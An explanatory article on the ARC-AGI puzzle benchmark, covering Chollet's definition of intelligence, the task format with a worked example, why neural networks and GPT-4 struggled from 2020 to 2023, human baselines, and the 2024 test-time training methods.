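# The ARC-AGI benchmark, why neural networks found its puzzles hard, and what test-time adaptation contributes

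## The puzzles of 2019 and what they were meant to measure

ARC-AGI is a series of artificial intelligence tests made up of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then a Google researcher known for Keras, a library for building neural networks, published the original tasks with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a long paper on why AI research needed a different kind of test. He named them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The name ARC-AGI came later, to distinguish the test from other benchmarks called ARC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Chollet means a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems its makers never prepared it for.

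People find most of the tasks easy, but for years neural networks failed nearly all of them. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, now describes scores on the 2019 tasks as close to saturation. A harder set in the same format followed in 2025, and a set of interactive games in 2026. Many of the systems that raised scores on the 2019 tasks keep adapting during the test, and whether that counts as general reasoning depends a good deal on what the puzzles were meant to measure.

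### One task, worked through

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the official page for the 2019 tasks, illustrates them with task 3aa6fb7a, which has two demonstration pairs (each an input grid with its correct output) and one test input. GEOMETOR's *004 • History*, a log of a language model working on the task, gives the grids as numbers. Below, a dot stands for a background cell, "o" for light blue and "#" for dark blue.

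```
Pair 1                 Pair 2                 Test
input     output       input     output       input

.......   .......      ....oo.   ....oo.      .....oo
.o.....   .o#....      .....o.   ....#o.      oo....o
.oo....   .oo....      ..o....   ..o#...      o......
....oo.   ....oo.      ..oo...   ..oo...      ...o...
.....o.   ....#o.      .......   .......      ...oo..
.......   .......      ....o..   ...#o..      .o.....
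.......   .......      ...oo..   ...oo..      oo.....
```

In the first pair, the input has two light-blue L-shapes of three cells each. The output keeps them and adds a dark-blue cell in the notch of each L, completing a two-by-two square. The second pair does the same with three L-shapes turned in various directions. The test input has four L-shapes. Counting from the top left, the correct output adds dark-blue cells at row 2, column 6; row 3, column 2; row 4, column 5; and row 6, column 1, and changes no other cells.

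The L at the upper left of the test grid has its notch at the bottom right, and none of the five L-shapes in the demonstrations faces that way. Someone who sees "a square with a corner missing" will hardly notice the difference. A program that had only recorded the orientations in the demonstrations would leave the notch blank and fail the task.

### Format, attempts and hidden tasks

Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 and need not be square. Each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs read as integers from 0 to 9. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* states that the choice of colour for each integer is arbitrary. Most tasks have two to four demonstration pairs (Chollet gives an average of 3.3) and one test input, occasionally two or three. The solver builds the output from scratch, including its height and width, and the answer counts only if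 every cell is right. Returning the test input above unchanged would get 45 of 49 cells right but score zero. Some teams track the share of correct cells to monitor progress, but it does not count towards the official score.

In 2019 a solver had three attempts at each test input, which Chollet thought enough to allow for the occasional ambiguous task and slips in filling in a grid. By the 2024 contest the limit had dropped to two, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Two is still the limit for tasks in this format, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page asks for exactly two predicted grids per test input and accepts the answer if either one matches, a rule called pass@2. The change has little effect on the chance of a lucky guess, since even a seven-by-seven grid of known size can be filled in 10^49 ways. It matters more to systems that generate many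 candidate answers and then have to choose which ones to submit. Several of the scores for commercial models in the 2024 report allowed only one attempt, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

The 2019 release had 1,000 tasks, 800 of them public and 200 hidden. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran the first ARC competition in 2020 and scored it on 100 of the hidden tasks, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the yearly contest since 2024, added a second hidden set in mid-2024 for testing commercial models. The strongest of these run only on their owners' servers, so testing them means sending the tasks there. The addition brought the number of task sets to four.

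| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Anyone | Learning the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone | Developers' own testing |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | The organisers, and companies whose models receive the tasks during a test | Scoring commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100, harder | The organisers only | Scoring contest entries, which run without internet access |

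Chollet and colleagues concede that all four competitions up to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks and that participants received roughly 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a tiny amount about the hidden answers, and developers can unintentionally tune their systems to that information. Chollet and colleagues also suspect, on anecdotal evidence, that the benchmark's task sets differ in how hard people find them, so a score of 50% on the public evaluation set may not be equivalent to 50% on the private one.

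At first there was little evidence of how well people did on the puzzles. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice. His evidence was that each task had been solved by at least one of three high-IQ testers. Two people later scored 97% and 98% on the private set. Mitchell cites a 2021 New York University study in which online workers got about 84% on forty tasks, but those came from the easier training set. In a larger study from the same university, ten workers tried each public evaluation task, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker. This shows that ordinary people can solve the tasks, but the average person's score is lower, and the two figures are easy to confuse when a headline compares "humans" with a machine.

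### How to buy a high score

Chollet objected that researchers measured progress towards intelligence by building systems to beat people at a chosen game or task. Chess was the classic example. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected that a machine able to play chess well would need planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning, because people need them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely through search, and it could do nothing but play chess.

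We can infer general ability from a human's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game and the abilities a strong player used to learn it would serve for other things too. A machine can play well without such abilities if its developers write the knowledge in by hand or supply so much practice that hardly any situation is new. Chollet illustrates the second method with a lookup table that stores situations with good responses. Given a new situation, it returns the response to the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, this table could master any video game without understanding it.

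Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top professionals at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. More training would have made it better with those 16 characters, but would not have shown whether it could learn a new game quickly.

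Chollet thinks a chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence, much as a written proof is a product of a mathematician's. He therefore rejects the objection that critics who deny the program is intelligent are showing the "AI effect", the habit of deciding that a task never required thought once a machine can do it. If he is right, only the process of acquiring skills can demonstrate intelligence, not any single skill, so a test has to measure that process.

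### The formula

So he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The full version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information something contains by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Simplified, it reads:

> intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The average is taken over a chosen range of tasks, so a system's intelligence is always relative to that range. It also covers the different courses of training a system might go through, and courses that end in failure add nothing.

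- Value is a weight for how much anyone cares about the task. It also puts tasks with different scoring systems on one scale.
- Skill is the level of performance the system has to reach, or the best level it can reach.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice. Take the system as it started out, add the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly, and ask what share of a working solution is still missing. Zero means that the practice already gave the answer away.
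- Priors are what the system had built in: the share of the solution already present before any learning.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, on the same scale. Irrelevant data costs nothing. A slow learner, though, pays again each time it has to see the same point before absorbing it.

Suppose two solvers take the same hidden test and each gets 40 tasks out of 100, the same 40. A leaderboard shows a tie. Let them start with equal built-in knowledge, worth 0.2 of a solution on each task, and let value and skill both be 1 and the generalisation difficulty 0.6. Solver A learns each rule from experience worth 0.4. Solver B needs experience worth 1.0, because it has to see much of the same information more than once. On each solved task A earns 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.0, and B earns 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. By this measure A is twice as intelligent as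 B. (The numbers are made up. Nobody can compute real ones exactly, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and Chollet speaks only of computable approximations.)

The definition has an odd consequence. If the shortest program that fits both demonstration pairs of the L-shape task is the one that completes squares, that program also solves the test, so the generalisation difficulty is zero and solving the task earns no credit. Chollet acknowledges that the measure runs against the usual intuition that the simplest explanation generalises best. He replies that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping more than the shortest summary of the past, which may leave out something needed later. That is plausible for a child's education but seems less so for the L-shape task.

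*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, raises a broader doubt. One speaker grants that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it, and the other asks what sort of efficiency is meant. The 2019 paper answers the second speaker's question, since its formula counts only information. Chollet mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as other things a solver might minimise, but leaves them out. A solver that uses a thousand times as much computation as its rival, with the same examples and built-in knowledge, therefore gets the same score. This omission became a problem once systems could raise their scores by searching longer.

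### From the definition to the puzzles

An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, not the output of the formula. To compare systems fairly, Chollet recommends fixing a level of skill, making sure the systems have similar built-in knowledge, and then seeing which one needs less experience to reach that level. ARC instead tries to hold knowledge and experience constant and compares skill, so it can stand in for the definition only as long as both stay constant. Two design choices are meant to keep them constant.

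The first concerns built-in knowledge. Any puzzle presupposes something, and Chollet wanted a list. He took it from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others developed and which describes the basic notions that humans seem to be born with or acquire in early childhood. The tasks assume four groups of them:

- Objects: neighbouring cells or cells of one colour form a thing, a thing persists when noise or another object partly covers it, and things affect each other by touching.
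- Goals: some outputs make most sense as the end state of a process with a purpose, such as a line finding its way round obstacles to a target. Chollet thinks this notion useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Numbers: counting, comparing and sorting small quantities, mostly below ten, with simple addition and subtraction.
- Elementary geometry and topology: lines and rectangles, symmetry, rotation, shifting and scaling, inside and outside, connecting points, copying.

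The L-shape task requires the notion of an object and some geometry. None of the tasks use language, arrows, letters or pictures of cats, because people have to learn those. A child and a program with the listed notions should start on equal terms.

Every task also has its own rule, to limit the experience a solver can bring to it. If all the tasks shared a rule or came from one generating program, a developer could get a high score in the way Chollet objected to, by training on unlimited examples or by working out the program. So he had people write the tasks by hand, and he kept the test tasks unknown to the solver and also to its developers, who could otherwise build the answers into a system that had never seen the tasks. That leaves a handful of demonstration pairs as the solver's only experience of each task. In the terms of *PotARCin*, the rule the solver infers from them is the skill,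 so each task is a small but complete episode of skill acquisition.

An ARC score can measure how well a system learns from a few demonstration pairs only if nobody can generate useful practice tasks. Chollet tried to choose tasks that "do not lend themselves well to artificially generating new data", but by 2024 researchers had released a collection of 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks, and the best contest entries relied on such material. A network that has practised on these tasks has far more experience than the demonstration pairs provide, and its score does not reflect that extra experience.

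Chollet also acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalisation each task requires, or shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else, which psychologists call a test's validity. Because some of the thousand tasks overlap, a program might be able to solve them by a shortcut, and he planned public contests partly to expose such shortcuts. He called his hopes for what a human-level solver could do "highly speculative" and compared them with Newell's hopes for chess.

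### Two ways to solve a task, and some vocabulary

One of two broad ways for a machine to attempt the L-shape task is induction, which means finding an explicit rule or program that fits the demonstrations and then running it on the test input. Here the program might check every two-by-two block and, wherever exactly three cells are light blue, paint the fourth dark blue. This program reproduces both demonstration outputs exactly, including all five dark-blue cells, and gives the right answer on the test input. Chollet expected solvers to work like this, by searching through programs in a small purpose-built language.

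In transduction, the system takes the demonstration pairs and the test input and produces the output grid directly, cell by cell, 49 values in this case. It produces no explicit rule, so whatever it has learned about L-shapes stays implicit.

An inductive solver can check its program against the demonstrations, and a program that gets one wrong is certainly wrong. But a program can pass this check and still fail the test, as happens with the one that fills only the three orientations seen in the demonstrations. A transductive solver has no program to check, but it can deal with rules that are hard to write down. Chollet and colleagues report that the two methods tend to solve noticeably different tasks, and that all the top scores in 2024 came from combining them.

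Most transductive solvers are neural networks. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training usually adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce the error on some examples, makes those changes, and repeats. Fine-tuning is further gradient descent on an already trained network, using a smaller set of examples from the job it is meant to do. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item inside the network, such as a word, a colour or an entire puzzle, and training adjusts these numbers along with the weights.

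Networks of the kind common in 2019 did all their learning before the test, and their weights stayed fixed after training. In Chollet's formalism, the training procedure is the "intelligent system", and the frozen network it produces is only a "skill program". On this view, giving a frozen network an ARC task tests only the skill program. Test-time training, which contestants widely adopted in 2024, fine-tunes the network on the demonstration pairs of the task it is about to answer, so some of the learning happens during the test.

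## Why neural networks failed from 2020 to 2023

A program with no neural network won the 2020 Kaggle contest, which ran for three months and had 914 teams. Teams could submit three grids per test input, and the winner solved 21 of the 100 hidden tasks.

### A search through hand-written operations

The winning program's author, Johan Sokrates Wind, competed as icecuber, and researchers now use that name for the program. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes its main component as a list of 142 functions that each transform a grid. Some rotate or reflect the grid, while others separate objects from the background or extract the object with the most coloured cells. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) reports that Wind arrived at the list by solving ARC tasks by hand.

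Given a task, icecuber works as follows:

1. It applies the functions to the input grids, then applies them again to the results, and keeps a record of which functions led to which grid.
2. It looks for a chain of functions that turns every demonstration input into its output. If it finds one, it runs the same chain on the test input.
3. If no chain fits exactly, it lays partial results on top of one another so as to leave as few wrong cells as possible in the demonstrations, and does the same for the test input.

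A search like this could solve the L-shape task in two steps if its list included a function that fills the smallest rectangle around each object. It would fill the rectangles with dark blue and then lay the original light-blue cells on top, leaving dark blue only in the notches.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee reran icecuber on the public tasks, where it solved 209 of the 400 training tasks (52%) and 160 of the 400 evaluation tasks (40%), compared with 21% of the hidden set. The hidden tasks may be harder, but a list of functions drawn from tasks its author had studied would also probably fit those tasks best. Chollet made the same complaint about chess programs, and Wind seems to have agreed with it. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) quote him as writing, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI". The runner-up searched through combinations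 of 50 hand-written operations and solved 19%. The two programs together solved about 31%, which was still the record in 2023.

Methods that learned from data scored far lower. *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, by the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases, lists vision models, sequence models and cellular automata among the ideas that entrants discussed. None worked without a lot of hand-coding. One team solved 7% of the hidden tasks by training a new small decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests) for each task to predict which part of the grid to crop out.

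Neural networks did somewhat better when they guided a search. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder, a system that writes programs in a small purpose-built language and trains a network to guess which functions a task is likely to need. With the network, the system solved 24 more tasks, a bigger gain than it got from trying five times as many programs. Even so, it solved only 70 of the public training tasks and 18 of the evaluation tasks.

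### GPT-3 and GPT-4

Researchers also tested large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 had learned from vast amounts of text but were not trained specifically for these puzzles. Researchers wrote each grid as rows of digits or colour names and asked the model for the output grid in the same form.

The way a puzzle was written as text affected how often GPT-4 solved it. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it on 50 easy tasks that a search program with only 15 functions had already solved. GPT-4 solved 5 when the digits ran together and the prompt held only instructions and the task. Putting a bar between the digits raised that to 11. GPT-4 solved 13 with the best prompts, which used colour words and included two other puzzles worked out step by step. GPT-3.5, the model before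 it, never solved more than 5. On the whole public training set, GPT-4 with the best encoding solved 81 of 400 tasks.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee got much the same result by another method. They allowed three guesses per task, using rotated or transposed versions of it (transposing swaps rows with columns). GPT-4 solved 59 training tasks with one guess and 85 with three, and 15 and 32 of the harder evaluation tasks. The small GPT-3 models they tried solved almost none. GPT-4 and DreamCoder had similar totals on the training tasks, but the sets of tasks they solved overlapped by only 37%, whereas icecuber had solved 94% of the tasks DreamCoder solved. This was an early sign that producing the grid directly and searching for a program suit different tasks.

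### People on the same tasks

Nobody had a good estimate of the average person's score until *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a New York University study, tested 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker received five random tasks from either the public training set or the public evaluation set and coloured in the answers on screen. Workers had three attempts at each task and learned after every attempt whether it was right. Almost all of the tasks (99%) were solved by at least one worker.

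People given three attempts at each task averaged 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, they averaged 60.2% on the evaluation tasks, which is the figure to compare with a machine's pass@2 score. About a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks left before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues estimated that the true three-attempt average was between 55.9% and 68.9%. A third of the people given evaluation tasks solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

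The table gives all scores with three attempts.

| Solver | Public training | Public evaluation | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average online worker | 76% | 64% | LeGris and colleagues |
| icecuber | 52% | 40% | Bober-Irizar and Banerjee |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 8% | Bober-Irizar and Banerjee |
| DreamCoder, adapted | 18% | 5% | Bober-Irizar and Banerjee |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 3% | Bober-Irizar and Banerjee |

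About one in ten of people's wrong answers was a copy of a grid on the screen, usually the test input. About 70% of their wrong answers had the right height and width, and on average 19% of the cells in these were wrong. Two solvers built on 2024 language models had the same average, but they got different cells wrong than people did.

A second attempt raised people's scores on the evaluation tasks by about a quarter, and the two machine solvers' scores by less than a tenth. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. The comparison is a little unfair because people knew their first answer was wrong, while at least one of the machine solvers had chosen all its guesses in advance.

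### One concept, many tasks

A correct answer doesn't show how the solver found it. Someone who solves a counting task may have counted, or may have noticed something else about the grid that happened to give the right output. Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC to distinguish these cases. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and wrote ten tasks for each, with three test inputs per task. In one sameness task, the solver keeps the objects that share a shape. In another, it keeps the lines that share a direction, and in a third it determines whether the two halves of a grid match. A solver that understands sameness should solve most of these tasks.

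The tasks were designed to be easy, and 415 people averaged 91%. Icecuber scored 52%. Given a very brief prompt, GPT-4 scored 19% or 25%, depending on how much randomness the experimenters allowed in its answers. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) used a fuller prompt with instructions and a solved example, which raised GPT-4's score to 33%.

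The scores for single concepts are more informative than the averages. Icecuber got 77% on extending a line to the edge of the grid, 37% on moving an object to the edge, and 23% on copying. The program that came second in the Kaggle contest got 57% on "top and bottom" when that meant position in the flat grid, but only 3% when it meant which object lay on top of another. People's scores ranged only from 83% to 97%. The gap between the second program's two scores makes it hard to believe that it grasped the concept, though some of the unevenness may only mean that it lacked an operation certain tasks needed.

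Wrong answers supported the same conclusion. One person correctly copied an object into a rectangle but also deleted the original, which the rule did not require. Icecuber's answer to the same task showed no sign of copying.

The 91% is not comparable with the H-ARC averages. Moskvichev and colleagues dropped 55 of their 482 participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations and another 12 for failing the simplest tasks, whereas the H-ARC averages include people who solved nothing. A few ConceptARC tasks also have shortcuts, such as copying the test input exactly.

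### New rules and fixed weights

Neural networks do best on inputs that resemble their training data. Each ARC task has its own rule, so memorizing the answers to other tasks does not solve a new one. A network trained from scratch on a single task would have about three examples to learn from, and would have to pick the correct output from as many as 10^900 possible grids.

Practice on other ARC tasks helped language models less than one might expect. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) describes fine-tuning Mistral and Llama-3, two families of open-weight models, on one group of ARC tasks and testing them on 100 others. Their scores rose but stayed below 10%.

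Language models could evidently pick up some patterns from the prompt alone. The public tasks had been online since 2019, so a model might have seen some of them in training, but recall is unlikely to explain all of the successes. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) reports that models still solved a fair number of tasks after the researchers replaced the usual symbols for colours with pieces of text drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

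These networks received a task's demonstration pairs only in the prompt. They could use the pairs while computing an answer, but their weights were frozen, so a network that was poor at following a column of cells after training stayed poor at it for the whole task. *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) provides the best evidence that this mattered. It reports that fine-tuning a network on each task's own demonstrations roughly tripled its accuracy on the private set.

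### One wrong cell

ARC gives no credit for a nearly correct grid. Suppose that a network picks the right value for each cell 99% of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance that a whole grid of 400 cells comes out right is

> 0.99^400 ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8%. For the 49 cells of the L-shape task it is 61%. The average output in the public evaluation set has 235 cells, which gives about 9%. To have an even chance on 400 cells, the network would need to be right on 99.83% of them.

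A language model has to write out every cell, including the ones the rule leaves unchanged. Participants in H-ARC could press a button to copy the test input and then change a few cells. A program like icecuber also doesn't have to produce each cell separately, because a function that fills holes fills all of them.

Real errors tend to occur together, so the chance of a perfect grid is higher than this calculation suggests for the same average accuracy. A solver that has misunderstood the rule gets many cells wrong at once, and one that has understood it may get them all right. Some failures came from one or two small mistakes. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee show a task on which a middle-sized model skipped one row and one yellow cell, while the largest model of the same family got everything right. Larger misses were more common, judging by the 19% of cells that the 2024 solvers got wrong in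 their failed grids. Strict scoring hid some progress, but allowing one or two wrong cells would probably not have made most failed answers count as correct.

### Columns in a line of text

A language model receives a grid as one long string. In the seven-column grids of the L-shape task, each cell comes seven cells after the one directly above it, and in a 30-column grid it comes 30 cells after. Two cells that touch vertically are therefore far apart in the text, and the model has to work out that they belong to the same object.

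Xu and colleagues tested how much the orientation of objects affects GPT-4's performance. For each of three types of task (filling in a shape, moving an object and piling objects up), they made 50 versions with horizontal objects and 50 with everything turned by 90 degrees. To a person, these are the same puzzles on their side. GPT-4 solved 46 of the horizontal filling tasks and 1 of the vertical ones. It solved 12 horizontal and 0 vertical moving tasks, and 32 horizontal and 0 vertical piling tasks.

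They then ran each grid through ARGA, the search program that had already solved their 50 easy tasks, and used only the part of it that groups cells into objects. GPT-4 received a list of objects and their properties in place of the grid. The gap between horizontal and vertical nearly disappeared, with 48 and 49 solved for filling, 21 and 20 for moving, and 42 and 37 for piling. On the 50 easy ARC tasks the score rose from 13 to 23. GPT-4's explanations improved too: with plain grids, only 3 of its 13 correct answers came with correct reasoning, and with object lists it was 20 of 23. (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, from 2025, repeats this kind of check on newer models.)

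### Perception or reasoning

*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, a post by the blogger anokas, argues that the models could reason well enough but had trouble reading the puzzles. Language models' scores fall as grids get larger, while people's scores do not, so larger grids presumably do not require more reasoning. The claim about people holds up fairly well. LeGris and colleagues found no relationship between grid size and difficulty on the evaluation tasks, and only a weak one on the training tasks. But the models' scores could also fall because of errors in writing the answer. A model that read every grid perfectly but got one cell in a hundred wrong in its answer would also do worse on larger grids.

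An obvious test of the perception argument is to show the model a picture. Mitchell and colleagues gave the 48 simplest ConceptARC tasks to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It solved 25% of them, compared with 69% for GPT-4 with text and 95% for people. Xu and colleagues tested it manually on their 50 easy tasks, and it solved 2. These results are weak evidence against the perception argument, because GPT-4V could not reliably transcribe a grid from an image. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest a reason: text flattens the layout, while an image keeps it, but the model cuts the image into patches that may not line up with the cells. Some later solvers did not use language models. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats each task as turning one image into another.

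A better test is 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles by Xu and colleagues in which every grid is a single row, so no object has vertical neighbours. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 puzzles when the rule was to shift a block by one cell, 12 when the shift was three cells, and 11 when the block had to move until it touched another. Reading columns was clearly not its only difficulty. With object lists, the same three scores rose to 50, 49 and 37. On puzzles this simple, GPT-4 could usually find and apply the rule once it was told what the objects were.

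The gain was much smaller on ordinary ARC tasks. Over all 400 public training tasks, object lists raised GPT-4's score from 81 to 97, or from 20% to 24%. ARGA has several ways of grouping cells into objects, and for each task Xu and colleagues used the grouping that ARGA rated best for finding a solution, which gave GPT-4 part of the answer. GPT-4 still failed on three-quarters of the tasks. In some of them ARGA's objects may have been wrong for the rule, and in others GPT-4 may have had the right objects and missed the rule, but the experiment doesn't show how many failures had each cause.

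## Training on each puzzle's examples in 2024

The two highest-scoring teams in the 2024 ARC contest both used test-time training. Each team took a language model much smaller than GPT-4 and fine-tuned it separately on each hidden task's demonstration pairs. This gives the solver no extra information, because every solver receives those pairs and the answer to the test input stays hidden.

### How a puzzle becomes a training set

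Teams differ in the details, but the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Before the test, the developers fine-tune a language model on a large stock of ARC-like tasks, so that it knows the format and has had practice with objects, symmetry and counting.
2. When a hidden task arrives, the program holds out one of its demonstration pairs. The other pairs serve as demonstrations, the held-out input as the test input and the held-out output as a known answer. Repeating this for each pair gives as many practice tasks as there are pairs.
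3. The program makes more versions of each practice task by augmentation. It rotates or flips all the grids in the same way, or swaps colours consistently throughout.
4. The network predicts the held-out outputs, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make the correct outputs more probable.
5. The adapted network answers the real test input several times, in different orientations and colourings. The program undoes the change on each answer and submits the two grids that come up most often.
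6. The program discards the weight changes and starts the next task with the network from step 1.

A grid has eight orientations: four rotations, and the same four for its mirror image. For a task with three demonstration pairs and ten colour swaps, this gives

> 3 held-out pairs × 8 orientations × 10 colour swaps = 240 practice tasks

The choice of ten is arbitrary, since ten colours can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, and the practical limit is time. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology capped the number of practice tasks at 250 per puzzle in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They went through the tasks twice in batches of two, so 240 tasks would mean 240 small weight updates.

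The demonstrations in the L-shape task lack only one orientation, with the notch at the bottom right, and augmentation supplies it. Rotating the first demonstration pair a quarter-turn clockwise moves the notch of its upper L from the top right to the bottom right. Some rules depend on direction, such as one that makes objects fall to the bottom edge. Because the program rotates all the grids of a practice task together, the objects fall sideways in every pair and the puzzle stays consistent. The network has to work out the direction from the other pairs.

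Step 4 takes less computing if the program leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A network stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 128 and A is 128 by 4,096, together they hold about 1 million, a sixteenth as many. The program can keep one copy of the network and make a new add-on for each task.

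### From blurred photographs to ARC

Akyürek and colleagues trace test-time training to "local learning", a method Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik described in 1992, which adjusts a model to the training examples most similar to the one it has to judge. The name "test-time training" comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues' *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019). They wanted image classifiers to cope with pictures unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy photographs.

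A photograph to be classified comes without a label, so Sun and colleagues needed a training task that didn't require one. They rotated the photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained part of the network to identify the rotation. After ten such updates on one photograph, the network classified it, and they discarded the updates. A network trained on still pictures classified 41.4% of video frames correctly. Adding the rotation task to its earlier training raised this to 42.4% with the weights fixed at test time, and updating the network on each frame raised it to 45.2%. ARC suits the method better because each task comes with a few solved examples of the skill being tested.

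Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who competed with others as MindsAI, brought the method to ARC. An early version of their system won the 2023 ARCathon, a contest run by the Swiss laboratory Lab42. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* describes the system, which used LongT5, a language model that reads the whole puzzle at once and so can interpret each input cell using the output that follows it. Models that read strictly from left to right can't do that, and those of similar size did substantially worse in their tests. Cole and Osman updated all the model's weights instead of training a small add-on, mainly because this was simple and reliable.

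Cole and Osman tested three sizes of the network on the private set, with two attempts per task and two hours on a single graphics processor. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Network | Fixed weights, one view | Plus augmentation and voting | Plus test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the practice data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Medium, all the practice data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
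| Large, about 10% of the practice data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

Test-time training helped at every size, but far more for the medium network than for the large one, which was better with fixed weights. Cole and Osman conclude that long practice on ARC-like tasks makes a network easier to adapt, perhaps because the network has already learned basic facts about the puzzles and can use the short training session to learn the new rule. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the networks differed in both size and practice, and a larger network can do less training in the two hours. Still, the result makes it unlikely that test-time training can replace practice beforehand.

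Cole and Osman suggest two reasons why the method works. First, it corrects wrong guesses about the rule. In one of their examples, the solver has to find the colour of the only line that doesn't cross any others. If that line is also the thinnest in the first few pairs, the network may learn to look for the thinnest line instead, and a held-out pair where the thinnest line crosses another will expose the mistake. Second, a network that has found the rule may still get a cell or two wrong, and practice on that rule makes it more accurate. A single wrong cell makes an ARC answer wrong, so the second effect could be large, but their experiments don't separate the two.

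### Taking the method apart

Akyürek and colleagues ran the most informative tests of the method's individual parts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, an open-weight language model with one billion weights, on artificial ARC-like tasks and tested it on 80 tasks from the public evaluation set, 20 from each of four levels of human difficulty. The network solved 5 tasks without test-time training and 29 with it. (The paper prints these as percentages in one place, but the differences it reports add up only if they are numbers of tasks.) They then changed one part of the method at a time.

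| Version | Tasks solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the held-out output, not on the other outputs as well | 26 |
| One add-on shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, without other pairs as context | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or other augmentation | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

Augmentation mattered most. Without it, a task with three pairs yields only three practice tasks, not counting reorderings. The training format mattered almost as much. When the network trained on each pair alone, without the others as demonstrations, it solved 11 fewer tasks. Training in the test's format, with demonstrations followed by a question, probably teaches the network both the task's rule and how to use demonstrations. It also avoids contradictions, because a rotated pair seen alone may require a different rule from the original.

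The shared add-on did worse because ARC tasks all look alike. A network trained on 80 different rules at once can only work out which one applies from the demonstrations, and the rules may require conflicting changes to its weights. Sharing one add-on helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, where each task comes with its own instructions. Test-time training with ten examples per task raised the average on that benchmark from 50.5% to 57.8%, a much smaller gain than on ARC. Scores on one task, evaluating logical expressions step by step, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

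Model size mattered less after test-time training than before it. The 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama solved the same number of tasks after training on each task's examples, although the larger one had solved more beforehand. On all 400 public evaluation tasks, the 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 18.3% to 47.1% with test-time training and voting across several orientations of each puzzle.

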